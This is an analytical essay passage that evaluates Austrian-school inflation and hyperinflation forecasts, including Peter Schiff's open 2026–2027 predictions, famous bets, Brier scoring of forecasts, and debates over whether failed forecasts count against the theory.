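In their 2023 paper *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated how wages, prices and expected inflation had affected one another before the pandemic. They then used those estimates to calculate how much energy prices, food prices, shortages of goods and job vacancies had each contributed to inflation. They attributed most of the early rise to energy, food and shortages of goods. The shortage of workers added little at first, but its effect grew and was slower to fade.

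The result helps explain how the inflation unfolded, but it does not separate supply from demand as cleanly as it may seem to. A shortage can occur because factories are making fewer cars or because more people want to buy them. Americans were buying far more goods than before the pandemic, partly with money the government had paid to households, so some of what the model counts as a shortage began with those payments.

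Robert Barro and Francesco Bianchi compared 37 rich countries in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries*. They started from the idea that if a government spends more without planning to raise taxes later, prices rise until inflation has reduced the real value of its existing debt enough to offset the extra spending. The same extra spending should therefore cause more inflation where the debt is small or matures soon, because there is less for inflation to erode. Inflation in 2020 to 2022 followed this pattern, and they estimated that it had paid for 40 to 50 percent of the extra spending.

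This supports the Austrian link between debt and prices but leads to a different forecast. In Barro and Bianchi's account, a burst of spending not backed by taxes raises the price level once, and then inflation stops. Inflation speeds up only if the government keeps spending this way.

Claudio Borio, who had warned about credit booms in 2003, studied the link between money growth and inflation with Boris Hofmann and Egon Zakrajšek in a 2023 bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements. They found that countries where money grew faster in 2020 generally had more inflation over the next two years, and that including money growth would have made inflation forecasts more accurate. They also found that money growth and inflation move almost one for one when inflation is high but are barely related when it is low, which helps explain why broad money was a poor guide to prices for most of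 the previous thirty years. They warned that their evidence did not prove that money growth caused the inflation.

The euro area is a useful check on all three explanations. Its governments handed out less cash and its broad money grew about half as fast, yet its inflation peaked higher than in the United States, at 10.6 percent, because it depended on Russian gas. Without food and energy, inflation peaked at 6.6 percent in the United States and 5.7 percent in the euro area. Expensive energy alone can produce a high headline rate for about a year. But the American price level never came back down, which would be hard to explain without the extra money and spending.

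The inflation of 2021 to 2023 partly supports the view that large deficits financed with new money raise prices. However, Congdon and Summers held that view without relying on Mises's theory, and a monetarist who followed M2 would have been right to worry about inflation in 2020 but not in 2009. Forecasters who gave equally strong warnings both times did not account for the difference between the two episodes.

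### The Fed raised rates anyway

Schiff has long argued that the Fed cannot fight inflation because higher interest rates would bankrupt the government. From March 2022 to July 2023 the Fed raised its policy rate by 5.25 percentage points, the fastest increase since Paul Volcker was chairman. It also let its bond holdings shrink by more than $2 trillion over the next few years.

Net interest on the federal debt was about $350 billion in fiscal 2021, or 9 percent of federal revenue. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reports that it rose 8 percent in fiscal 2026 to $1.05 trillion. That was 19 percent of revenue, a heavy burden, but Congress covered it by borrowing from willing lenders, and the Fed did not have to create the money.

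The Austrian account also expects the Fed to back down when firms that depend on cheap credit begin to fail. Such a failure came on March 10, 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had bought long-term bonds when rates were near zero, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The failure fits the theory of malinvestment fairly well, since the bank had treated a temporary interest rate as lasting. The Fed lent freely to other banks but still raised its rate twelve days later, and twice more by the end of July.

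The rate increases may not fully explain the fall in inflation. Inflation began falling in the summer of 2022, but the Fed's rate stayed below it until the spring of 2023. Oil had also become cheaper, and the backlogs at the ports had cleared. But the rate increases contradict the argument that the Fed could not raise rates, whether or not they lowered inflation.

Schiff now makes a weaker version of the claim. On *The Peter Schiff Show Podcast* in November 2026, he said that rates high enough to beat inflation would push the government's interest bill to $3 or $4 trillion a year, against barely $5 trillion in taxes. The bill would reach that level only if the government paid about 9 to 12 percent on all the debt it owes to the public, whereas rates of a little over 5 percent were enough to beat inflation last time.

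### Dorsey and Srinivasan

The two most famous hyperinflation forecasts of these years came from the technology industry. On October 22, 2021, Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter, posted that hyperinflation was "going to change everything" and was already happening, and added that it would soon come to the United States. CPI inflation was 5.4 percent in the latest report at the time and peaked eight months later at a little more than 9 percent. The fund manager Cathie Wood replied with a forecast of falling prices, which was also wrong.

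Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bet on his forecast that the United States would have hyperinflation. A commentator who posts under the name James Medlock had offered to bet anyone $1 million that it would not. Srinivasan accepted on March 17, 2023, a week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. He proposed that Medlock put up one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, against his own $1 million. Under these terms, Srinivasan would win if a bitcoin was worth more than $1 million after 90 days.

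These were terrible terms even for someone who expected hyperinflation. Inflation of 50 percent a month multiplies prices by about 3.4 in three months, but for bitcoin to reach $1 million just by keeping its purchasing power, other prices would have had to more than triple every month. Srinivasan could instead have bought 38 bitcoins with his $1 million and kept all the gains if he was right.

He gave up in early May, six weeks before the deadline, with bitcoin at about $28,000. He paid $500,000 each to Medlock, to a charity, and to a group that supports bitcoin's programmers, and said he had spent the money to draw attention to a coming crisis. Consumer prices rose by about 1 percent over the 90 days.

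Neither Dorsey nor Srinivasan is an Austrian economist, and both had a large stake in bitcoin. Their forecasts belong in a record of hyperinflation warnings, but they are not evidence against Mises's theory.

### Prices, debt and gold in late 2026

Inflation fell to 2.3 percent in April 2025 and was 2.4 percent in January 2026, according to The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026). It rose after the war with Iran made oil expensive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 4.2 percent in May, and it was 3.7 percent in September. There is no twelve-month figure for October 2026 because a government shutdown stopped the Bureau from collecting prices in October 2025.

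Energy accounts for most of the change. Energy prices rose 16.3 percent in the year to August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 2.4 percent, slightly lower than in December. Core inflation is higher on the Fed's preferred measure, which covers a wider range of spending. *The Inflation Gauge* (Der Stieg, 2026) gives that measure's latest readings as 3.8 percent overall and 3.3 percent for core, both well above the Fed's 2 percent target.

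In *Year-End Special*, on December 31, 2025, Schiff predicted that 2026 would bring weaker growth and stronger inflation. His forecast was at least half right. He expected tariffs to raise consumer prices, but a slower core inflation rate does not suggest that they were the main cause of the stronger inflation.

Federal debt passed $40 trillion in August (CBS News, *National debt tops $40 trillion after doubling in less than a decade*). The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to pay about $20 trillion in interest over the next ten years (Pringle 2026, *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*). Ten-year Treasury yields are at their highest in 24 years, but they are still in single digits. Nobody who expected prices to double every few months, or even every few years, would lend to the Treasury for a decade at that rate.

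The dollar index rose from 90 at the end of 2020 to about 114 in September 2022 as the Fed raised rates, then fell to about 98 by the end of 2025. The dollar was still worth more against other currencies than before the worst inflation in 40 years, partly because other countries had inflation too.

Gold has performed very well since 2020, but the gains did not come when someone relying on a simple inflation forecast would have expected them. The table shows roughly what $10,000 invested at the end of 2020 was later worth, with dividends and interest reinvested.

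| Investment | End of 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | $9,700 | $22,900 |
| Ten-year Treasury bonds | $7,900 | $8,700 |
| Large American companies (S&P 500) | $10,500 | $19,600 |
| Needed to keep up with the CPI | $11,400 | $12,400 |

Gold lost value in the two years of highest inflation, then more than doubled in three years when inflation was mostly around 3 percent. One reason for the rise is that central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, after Western governments froze Russia's foreign reserves. In 2026 gold again moved in the opposite direction to inflation, falling from $4,745 an ounce in April, according to SchiffGold's *CPI Hits 3.3%, Consumer Sentiment Hits Record Low* (2026), to about $4,070 in early November. Investors expected the Fed to raise rates, and higher rates make an asset that pays no interest less attractive.

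The advice to avoid Treasury bonds proved right after 2020. Investors who bought ten-year bonds at the end of that year had lost about 30 percent of their money's purchasing power five years later. But anyone who had followed the advice since 2009 had already missed a decade of decent returns.

### Forecasts still open

Schiff is by far the most active Austrian forecaster today, and he now gives numbers and dates more often than he used to. Most of the forecasts in the table come from his podcast in October and November 2026. He forecast a dollar crisis in January, in Fox Business' *Economist warns coming financial crisis*. He forecast double-digit inflation around March, in the podcast interview *Inflation Is Going to Double Digits*. Pan reports the housing forecast in *Peter Schiff warns of a US housing crisis 'much bigger' than 2008*. Where Schiff set no exact test, the table suggests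 one.

| Schiff's forecast | Deadline | A hit would be | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 5 percent in 2026 is "in play" | December 2026 | CPI at least 5 percent higher than in December 2025 | Up 4.15 percent by October |
| Inflation above 7 percent in 2027 | December 2027 | CPI more than 7 percent higher than in December 2026 | 3.7 percent in the year to September 2026 |
| Interest on the debt passes Social Security spending | 2027 | Net interest larger than Social Security spending in fiscal 2027 | $1.05 trillion against more than $1.6 trillion |
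| A dollar and government debt crisis | End of 2027 | The dollar index falls by a quarter within a year while Treasury yields rise | Nothing close to this |
| Double-digit inflation | None | CPI up 10 percent over any twelve months | A 2026 peak of 4.2 percent |
| The Fed gives up raising rates and returns to QE | None | Large bond purchases while inflation is above 3 percent | One quarter-point rise, then a pause |
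| A housing crisis "much bigger" than 2008 | None | National house prices fall by more than 27 percent | Sales very weak, no comparable fall |

The first forecast will probably fail because Schiff's 4.15 percent is not adjusted for seasonal price changes. Unadjusted prices usually rise early in the year and then level off, and they fell slightly between October and December in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the index at 337.5 in October, and it would have to reach about 340.3 by December for the forecast to hold.

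The 7 percent forecast for 2027 is the best of the group because anyone can check it in January 2028. Schiff reasonably points to producer prices, which rose 1.3 percent in September, and import prices, which rose 8.1 percent over the year. But he also supports the forecast by assuming that a single month's rate will continue for a year. This turns the 0.6 percent rise in the CPI in September into annual inflation of 7.4 percent, but it would also have turned the 0.4 percent fall in June into deflation of almost 5 percent. Over the seven months from April to October, the CPI rose at an annual rate of 3.8 percent.

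Schiff forecast that federal interest payments would exceed Social Security spending even if rates stayed where they were. This forecast is almost certain to fail, because interest payments would have to grow by more than half in a single year.

A dollar crisis is harder to define. The dollar index fell by about a quarter in the year after February 1985, but Treasury yields fell too, and the American government welcomed the dollar's decline. In a crisis of the kind Schiff describes, lenders would have to demand much higher rates because they no longer trusted the dollar. He says central banks are replacing Treasury bonds with gold. A White House spokesman answered that foreign holdings of Treasury bonds had recently reached a record. Both can be true, because private investors abroad have been buying the bonds. Schiff also says that this crisis will be "all in America" and that the rest of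 the world will benefit. He made much the same argument before 2008, when the rest of the world suffered badly.

In December 2025, Schiff told Kitco News (2025) that nobody could predict what would set off the crisis, so people should already be "pretty much out of the dollar". In November 2026, he warned that the country might not get through the current Republican administration without a crisis, according to Stocktwits' *Peter Schiff Warns 'Final Stages' Of Economic Collapse Are Here*. This moves the latest date in his forecast from the end of 2027 to January 2029, when the administration's term ends.

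Schiff bases his housing argument on mortgage rates of about 7.5 percent. He estimates that lenders hold $8.5 trillion of older fixed-rate mortgages at an average of 4.6 percent, worth about $2 trillion less than their face value. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of losses of this kind, so banks are at risk. But the same fixed rates protect homeowners, whose payments have not gone up. Before 2008, many borrowers had loans whose payments jumped after a few years, forcing them to sell or default. If owners can afford to stay in their homes, sales may remain low for years without a crash in prices.

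On October 23 he warned that share prices could crash and a recession could come before the November 3 elections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Impending Recession Bullish for Gold'* (2026). There was no crash before the elections. Later in November, by his own figures, the Nasdaq was about 12 percent below its high.

Other warnings have no deadline. Faber's "100 percent sure" forecast of hyperinflation is still formally open after more than 17 years. *The Specter of Hyperinflation*, the Mises Wire article quoted earlier, gives no date either, but its readers could watch for velocity rising well above its pre-pandemic level while people exchange their savings for foreign currency and goods, which would be an early sign of a crack-up boom.

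### Would an AI bust be an Austrian one?

Schiff most recently warned that shares in artificial intelligence companies are "only the subprime of this crisis", comparing them to the risky mortgages that failed first in 2007. He blames decades of cheap money for a bubble in almost everything. His evidence includes a 64 percent fall in the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

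AI investment resembles the mine in the Austrian example. Companies pay for data centres and power plants now and will find out over many years whether customers want what these facilities produce. If they have built too much, they will not recover some of the money.

The timing fits the theory less well, because spending on AI took off in 2023 and 2024, when the Fed's rate was above 5 percent for more than a year, its highest level since 2001. The biggest companies also paid for much of the early construction from their own profits. An Austrian economist can reply that the natural rate had risen even higher because investment looked so promising, or that investors were still spending gains from the cheap money of 2020 and 2021. Both are possible, but nobody can observe the natural rate, and excitement about a new technology would explain the same boom without any mistake by the Fed.

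A fall in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about Austrian theory, and the order of events would be a better test. According to the theory, credit tightens first, builders who rely on borrowed money abandon half-finished projects, and the worst losses fall on the assets that take longest to pay off. If investment collapsed while credit was still easy, because customers would not pay enough for the products, Schiff would have predicted the bust but misidentified its cause. He has given no date for it, so continued growth cannot yet count as a failed forecast.

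## How the forecasts score, and whether failure counts against the theory

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what event the forecaster expected, by what date, and with what probability. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock ask pundits for claims that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could say whether the claim came true without asking its author what it meant. Murphy's bet on 10 percent inflation before January 2013 passes easily, but "the dollar will collapse" fails because people could disagree about whether a 20 percent fall is a collapse.

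The usual way to score a probability comes from weather forecasting. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 2 percent scores 0.0004, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, and a forecaster who was "100 percent sure" scores 1, the worst possible score.

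Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but announces *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes a crash has a 20 percent chance has an expected score of 0.16 if they say so and 0.80 if they say the crash is certain.

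### Scores for some well-known forecasts

Few forecasters of high inflation gave probabilities, but a minimum probability can be inferred from a bet. An even-odds bet is worth taking only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is at least 50 percent. Murphy needed a slightly higher chance because, as a reader pointed out under Henderson's post on Econlib (2012), inflation would have reduced the value of the $500 he stood to win. After a 10 percent rise in prices, $500 would have bought only what about $455 bought before, so he needed a chance of about 52 percent to break even.

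We can infer much less from the bet about Henderson, who might have put the chance of 10 percent inflation at 40 percent or at 1 percent. Longer odds reveal more, such as the 49 to 1 that DeLong gave the economist Noah Smith in a bet on high inflation, which a reader of Econlib (2013) mentioned. Smith would break even if the chance of high inflation were 2 percent, so DeLong presumably thought it was no higher than that. These inferences assume that people bet for the money. Murphy told Henderson that their bet had been one of the most enjoyable ways he had ever lost $500, so he may have accepted it at a probability slightly below his break-even point.

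The table scores forecasts that came with a probability or a bet. Where the forecaster gave no date, it allows ten years.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne, 1970: devaluation by the end of 1971 | 90 percent | Yes | 0.01 |
| Browne, 1970: runaway inflation | 33 percent | No | 0.11 |
| Browne, mid-1970s: runaway inflation | 75 percent | No | 0.56 |
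| Ruff, 1979: the next recession becomes an inflationary depression | 70 percent | No | 0.49 |
| Faber, 2009: hyperinflation | 100 percent | No | 1.00 |
| Murphy, 2009: 10 percent inflation before 2013 | At least 50 percent | No | At least 0.25 |
| White, 2013: 5 percent inflation before 2020 | At least 50 percent | No | At least 0.25 |
| Summers, 2021: rising inflation | 33 percent | Yes | 0.44 |
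| Economists surveyed in October 2022: a recession within a year | 63 percent | No | 0.40 |

Summers gave one of the most useful warnings of 2021, but his Brier score is worse than the minimum for Murphy's bet because he put the chance of rising inflation at only one in three, and inflation rose. Most economists at the time thought it less likely, and someone who had said 5 percent would have scored 0.90, which is worse still. Brier scores are useful for comparing forecasts of the same event, or averages over many events, but a single score is not very informative.

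Forecasters who habitually expect disaster can score badly over a longer record. American consumer prices rose by 10 percent or more in only three of the 78 calendar years from 1948 to 2025 (1974, 1979 and 1980). A forecaster who put the chance of such a rise at 50 percent every year would have had an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who always said 4 percent would have averaged 0.037, and one who always said 0 percent would have done almost as well, at 0.038.

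Brier scores thus penalize forecasters only slightly for ignoring rare disasters. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite for anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen, or who, like Faber, is 100 percent sure of an event that does not happen.

### The 2010 letter to Bernanke

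Many warnings are too vague to score. In November 2010, as the Fed began its second round of QE, Asness, Boskin and colleagues published *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke* urging it to stop. They wrote that the planned purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" but did not say how much inflation, by when, or how likely it was. Inflation reached 3.9 percent within a year, and signatories and critics could have disagreed about whether that bore out the warning.

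Most of the letter's signers did not belong to the Austrian school, though critics often use the letter against it. The signers from outside the school included the economist John Taylor, the historian Niall Ferguson, the magazine editor William Kristol and several fund managers. The financial writer James Grant was probably the signer closest to the Austrians.

In October 2014, Bloomberg interviewed nine of what it counted as 23 signatories (the version on the Manhattan Institute's website lists 24). Consumer prices had risen by about 2 percent a year since the letter, and unemployment had fallen from 9.8 to 6.1 percent. All nine stood by what they had signed, for different reasons:

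- Ferguson told critics to notice the word "risk" and the absence of a date.
- Grant said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, if not at the checkout counter.
- Taylor said the letter's other warnings had also come true, and called the recovery the slowest ever.
- Geoffrey Wood, a British economist, thought everything had "panned out" but that economists should be more cautious about timing.

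Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, was the most candid, saying that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". He then predicted that core inflation would eventually go above 2 percent. It did, but the Fed was aiming for 2 percent inflation, so the forecast would have come true sooner or later even if policy had completely succeeded.

The letter's publishers had already defended it in the Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right*, written around the end of 2013. They conceded that standard measures did not show strong inflation but argued that the dollar had lost value because it bought 6.09 Chinese yuan instead of 6.8. That is a fall of about 10 percent against a currency the Chinese government was allowing to rise. Against the currencies of other rich countries, the dollar was slightly higher than at the time of the letter. The signatories had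 not said how to measure "debasement", so their defenders could choose which exchange rate to use afterwards.

*Et in Arcadia Inflation* (2014), a post on a sociology blog, sorted the signatories' responses into ignoring the question, denying the error, equivocating, and trying to convert others. It compared the signatories to the cult in *When Prophecy Fails*, a study of people who expected the end of the world. The comparison is unfair to those who did not reply. One was travelling, and the economist Ronald McKinnon had died the day before Bloomberg called.

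Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, declined to comment to Bloomberg but then wrote *The Inflation Imputation* for RealClearMarkets. He argued that warning of a risk is different from predicting an event. If an earthquake has become ten times as likely as usual, it makes sense to warn people even though it probably won't happen. But he also thought that people who go out of their way to warn of a risk owe the public some admission when nothing happens, and he offered a partial one.

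Half is about right if the warning was of a modest increase in risk. Suppose that the normal chance of an earthquake is 1 percent a year and that someone warns it has risen to 10 percent. A listener who at first finds both figures equally believable should, after four quiet years, still give the warning a 41 percent chance of being right. If the warning had been of a 50 percent risk each year, that chance would be only 6 percent. Asness's defence is therefore sound if the signatories had a modest risk in mind, but nobody can tell whether they did.

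He also argued, wrongly, that everyone had missed how little of the new money would be lent and spent. Krugman had pointed to Japan's experience, and Boyapati to banks' reluctance to lend. Asness proposed to treat the question as settled once monetary policy and employment were back to normal without high inflation. By early 2019 the Fed's rate was above 2 percent, unemployment was below 4 percent, and inflation was still low. The Fed had not sold most of its bonds, so he could reasonably have waited a little longer. The inflation of 2021 does not prove him right, because by then the government and the Fed had created a great deal of additional money.

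### Faber's stock market calls

Faber's hyperinflation forecast is a single case, but the investment research firm CXO Advisory has graded 164 of his forecasts about American shares. Its *Guru Grades* covers 6,582 public forecasts by 68 experts, which the firm collected between 2005 and 2012. Faber was right 44.6 percent of the time, slightly below the experts' average of 47.4 percent.

CXO Advisory compared each forecast with the later return on the S&P 500, allowing for the market's usual tendency to rise. If an expert was optimistic about the next six months and the index rose by only 1 percent, the firm marked the call wrong, because a normal six-month gain is about 4 percent.

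Faber has done much worse recently. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) gives him 15 correct calls out of 52 since 2022, or 29 percent, as of December 2, 2026. Always predicting that shares would rise would have been right 62 percent of the time, while pessimistic calls were right only 23 percent of the time. If Faber's 7 optimistic and 45 pessimistic calls had succeeded at those rates, he would have been right about 15 times, which matches his actual record. His low grade therefore comes from being pessimistic in a rising market and shows neither unusually good nor unusually bad timing.

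CXO Advisory looks only at share prices and leaves out forecasts that depend on other data, so these grades do not measure how well Faber forecasts inflation. Very high inflation can push up share prices in money terms, as it did in Germany in the early 1920s, so someone who correctly predicted it could still get a bad grade for being pessimistic about shares. The firm also warns that successive calls often rest on the same information. Faber's 52 calls may therefore amount to only a few separate opinions.

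### Experts with one big idea

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how well experts predict. According to Scientific American's *Financial Flimflam*, he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts in politics, economics, history and journalism. He typically asked them for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. They did little better than random guessing.

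Some experts did better than others, and how they thought mattered most. The worst forecasters, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", knew one big thing, applied it to more and more subjects, were confident, and had little patience with people who disagreed. The better ones, whom he called "foxes", distrusted grand theories, combined information from many sources, and were modest about their own forecasts.

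Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea, is about individual people, and a school can contain both hedgehogs and foxes. Some Austrians do resemble hedgehogs. A reader of Caplan's blog called Murphy a classic example, and Peter Schiff blames cheap money for trouble in housing, shares, the dollar and the government's finances. But Boyapati and Murphy started from the same theory and reached opposite conclusions about inflation, because Boyapati looked closely at why banks might not lend. Tim Congdon also relied on one big idea, the growth of broad money, and made perhaps the best inflation forecast of 2020.

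In the Cato Unbound exchange, John Cochrane argued that hedgehogs understand how causes lead to effects, so they should be good at conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if the government adopts a certain policy. Tetlock had mostly asked for unconditional forecasts. In their reply, Gardner and Tetlock called Cochrane's idea reasonable and worth testing, but they had doubts because there was almost no evidence that experts predict policy changes better than they predict the results, and because experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. The idea is also hard to test, because when a conditional forecast fails, the forecaster can usually say that the government did not quite meet the condition.

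Many Austrian forecasts have that problem because they depend on the Fed staying on its present course. But some forecasts have clear conditions. Ron Paul and Lewis Lehrman's 1982 forecast was conditional on the country staying off the gold standard. It did, so the forecast's failure counts against the theory.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, suggested combining the detailed knowledge of foxes with a hedgehog's formal model. Gardner and Tetlock wanted his method tested against a simple average of the experts' forecasts, which is often hard to beat. They also accepted that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the spectacular correct predictions. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, which fits what Denrell and Fang found about extreme forecasts.

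### What Mises and Hayek thought economists could predict

Mises thought economists could use theory to predict what kind of effect a policy would have but not how large it would be, so their poor forecasts would not have surprised him. A reader commenting on Caplan (2016) quotes Mises as writing that such prediction "can be only 'qualitative'". The reader concludes that Murphy made his bet as an entrepreneur and not as an economist, and compares asking whether losing it changed Murphy's theory to asking Elon Musk whether a failed launch made him doubt astrophysics.

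On this view, the theory implies only that new money makes prices higher than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe what prices would have been, so the actual inflation rate can neither confirm nor contradict the theory.

Hayek's position was more open to testing. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that an economy depends on more facts than any observer can collect, so economists can make only "pattern predictions" about its general behaviour. He compared this to a ball game between equally skilled players. A spectator who knows the rules can say what kinds of moves to expect but cannot predict the score without knowing the state of each player's muscles and attention.

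But Hayek insisted that evidence could prove such predictions false. He said his own explanation of unemployment would be wrong if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not put people out of work. He also made a pattern prediction about the 1970s. He argued that inflation had drawn workers into jobs that could last only while it kept accelerating, so substantial unemployment was bound to return once it stopped accelerating.

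Hayek's prediction soon seemed correct. Inflation peaked that same month, and unemployment rose to 9 percent by May 1975. It rose even higher when Volcker brought inflation down in the early 1980s. However, Milton Friedman had made a similar prediction in the 1960s without Austrian theory, so this is not evidence for Hayek's explanation in particular. After June 2022, inflation fell quickly but unemployment stayed low, contrary to the pattern. An Austrian economist could answer that the boom had been too short to draw many workers into the wrong jobs, which would be a fair answer if the economist had said so in advance.

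### Did Murphy's bet test the theory?

In *Learning From Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman*, Murphy argued that his bet had nothing to do with Austrian business cycle theory. He had added his own judgement that people would not want to hold so many dollars. He did not trust Bernanke's promise to withdraw the new money smoothly, and he thought other investors would soon agree and get rid of dollars. In late 2009 he was confident enough to expect this within about two years.

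He compared his mistake to one by Christina Romer, President Obama's chief economic adviser. In January 2009, she and Jared Bernstein forecast that unemployment would peak at about 8 percent if Congress passed a stimulus plan. Congress passed one, and unemployment reached 10 percent, but DeLong did not ask Romer to give up Keynesian economics. Krugman, quoted in *This* (2012), answered that "fundamental predictions of a model" differ from predictions that an economist merely happens to make. He thought Romer's forecast came from guesses about private spending that owed little to Keynesian theory, while Austrian theory did imply high inflation.

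Murphy accepted the distinction but said it was a better defense for him than for Romer. He was right that the theory of booms does not imply rising consumer prices. Daniel Kuehn, an economist who often criticized Murphy, agreed in *This is a good point from Bob Murphy* (2012) that judging a science by its predictions is less straightforward than many people think.

One way to check such a defence is to ask whether the forecaster would have credited the theory if the forecast had come true. Murphy probably would have, since in an August 2011 article that Scott Sumner quotes on Econlib (2015), he said Austrian economics "certainly gives advance warning of the major trends in the economy". In the same article, Murphy warned that "massive price inflation" could wipe out people on fixed incomes. Sumner also asked whether a fall in share prices could support the theory if the rebound a few days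 later did not weaken it.

### What would count against the theory?

A forecast usually rests on several assumptions, so a failure shows only that at least one of them was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. A failed forecast can still be evidence against the theory. Suppose someone gives a theory a 60 percent chance of being right and a separate judgement about money demand a 50 percent chance, and expects high inflation only if both are right. If inflation stays low, the chance of being right falls to 43 percent for the theory and 29 percent for the judgement.

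Repeated failures do more damage to the theory. If forecasters make two forecasts from the same theory, each using a new judgement with a 50 percent chance of being right, and both forecasts fail, the chance that the theory is right falls to 16 percent. Even if they blame the judgement each time, the theory loses credibility too.

The calculation applies only to ideas that the forecast needs. Murphy's bet required investors to conclude that the Fed was trapped and to flee the dollar, which is how Mises's crack-up boom begins, but it did not require the theory of booms. Mises gave no date for a crack-up boom, so the bet does not refute his account. Forecasts that the United States is close to one have failed repeatedly since the 1970s, so that belief deserves much less confidence than it once did.

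When Henderson asked on Econlib whether any evidence could convince Austrians that their theory of booms was wrong, Roger Koppl answered that astronomers were right not to abandon Newton's theory solely because Mercury's orbit did not quite match it. He accepted that economists might lose interest in Austrian theory if it kept failing to apply where they expected it to. Physicists did eventually count Mercury's orbit as evidence against Newton, after astronomers failed to find an undiscovered planet that would explain the discrepancy and Einstein explained it with a new theory in 1915.

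The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging such repairs by whether they predict anything new. Boyapati's explanation of why banks would not lend passes this test fairly well, because he published it while others still expected high inflation. Murphy's 2011 explanation that the euro crisis had driven investors into dollars came after prices had failed to rise as he expected.

A reader gave Henderson a more direct answer, listing three findings that would hurt the theory:

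- New money spreads evenly through the economy, so that nobody gains by receiving it early.
- New credit pays for long-term projects only to the extent that people are willing to postpone consumption.
- New credit goes mainly to consumer industries such as retail, and not to long-term investment.

Another Austrian economist, Nicolás Cachanosky, said the theory's distinctive claim is that interest rates change how long production takes. He would not call the theory wrong merely because the effect turned out to be small. But researchers can measure the effect, and the studies by Gertsen and by Lester and Wolff had conflicting results.

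Murphy also proposed tests that suit the theory better than a bet on consumer prices. He pointed out that, measured from the start of the housing bust, five of the six states with the largest falls in house prices were also among the six with the largest rises in unemployment. Construction lost a larger share of its jobs than manufacturing, and factories making durable goods lost a larger share than other factories. But most theories of recessions predict these patterns too. Li compared a larger number of places, using cities instead of states, and found no such link between house prices and total employment.

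Henderson's question about evidence also applies to other schools. Murphy asked him what would shake his faith in the efficient-markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. Henderson replied that evidence had already made him much less confident in it. Bryan Caplan (2012) asked Horwitz and other Austrians which important findings by mainstream economists most Austrians did not know or appreciate. He asked for their own views and ruled out answers that began with what Hayek would say. The argument was still going in November 2024, when Murphy defended Mises's method in the podcast episode *Responding to Bryan Caplan's Continued Critique of the Austrians* (2024).

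### Did the forecasters learn from their mistakes?

Krugman (2018), in *The durability of inflation derp*, argued that economists whose forecasts fail should admit the mistake, try to understand it, and change their framework so that they do not repeat it. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, none of the economists who had predicted runaway inflation between 2009 and 2011 had even admitted the mistake. He blamed politics, saying that predicting disaster from money creation pleases powerful people on the right and that forecasters face no penalty for being wrong.

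Krugman was wrong about the first step, admitting error. Murphy had written "I screwed up" on December 31, 2012, before he formally lost the bet. Asness had made his half admission, and Allan Meltzer, whom Krugman named, had conceded that those who expected low inflation had been right so far. Murphy eventually took the second step too, in the chapter where he examined eight explanations for low inflation.

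Murphy's critics have a better case on the third step. In *Robert Murphy's Bet That Inflation Was Just Around the Corner*, DeLong accused him of not changing his views by "even one iota" and suggested that he close his blog for five years and study at Krugman's feet. Murphy replied with a list of things he had changed his mind about, including the effect of unemployment benefits and the burden of government debt. The change most relevant to his bet was that he now thought abolishing the IRS was more urgent than abolishing the Fed, because inflation was less of a danger than he had believed. His political priorities had changed, but his view of how money affects prices was much the same.

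Economists of any school adjust their models more often than they change their core beliefs. Murphy thought Krugman and DeLong had changed their minds about when governments should rely on spending and when on monetary policy, but never about whether governments should support demand. In Truthout's *Americans Still Waiting for Predicted Hyperinflation*, Krugman says he rethought his views on currency crises after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, and on government debt after a wrong prediction in 2003.

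Henderson noted on Econlib (2016) that Krugman and Lawrence Summers had also predicted high inflation, in a 1982 memo written when both worked for President Reagan's economic advisers. Rothbard made a similar mistake that year. Henderson wanted failed forecasters to say that they had been wrong, but did not think they needed to apologise.

Murphy received more ridicule than many people who made wilder forecasts, partly because his bet made the mistake easy to prove. In Econlib's *Hail Bob Murphy* (2012), Caplan promised not to shame anyone who loses a bet to him, saying such a person has more honour than people who never risk anything on their predictions. One reader objected that $500 was too little to exempt Murphy from criticism. Another replied that the money hardly mattered, because a bet forces both sides to admit in public who was right.
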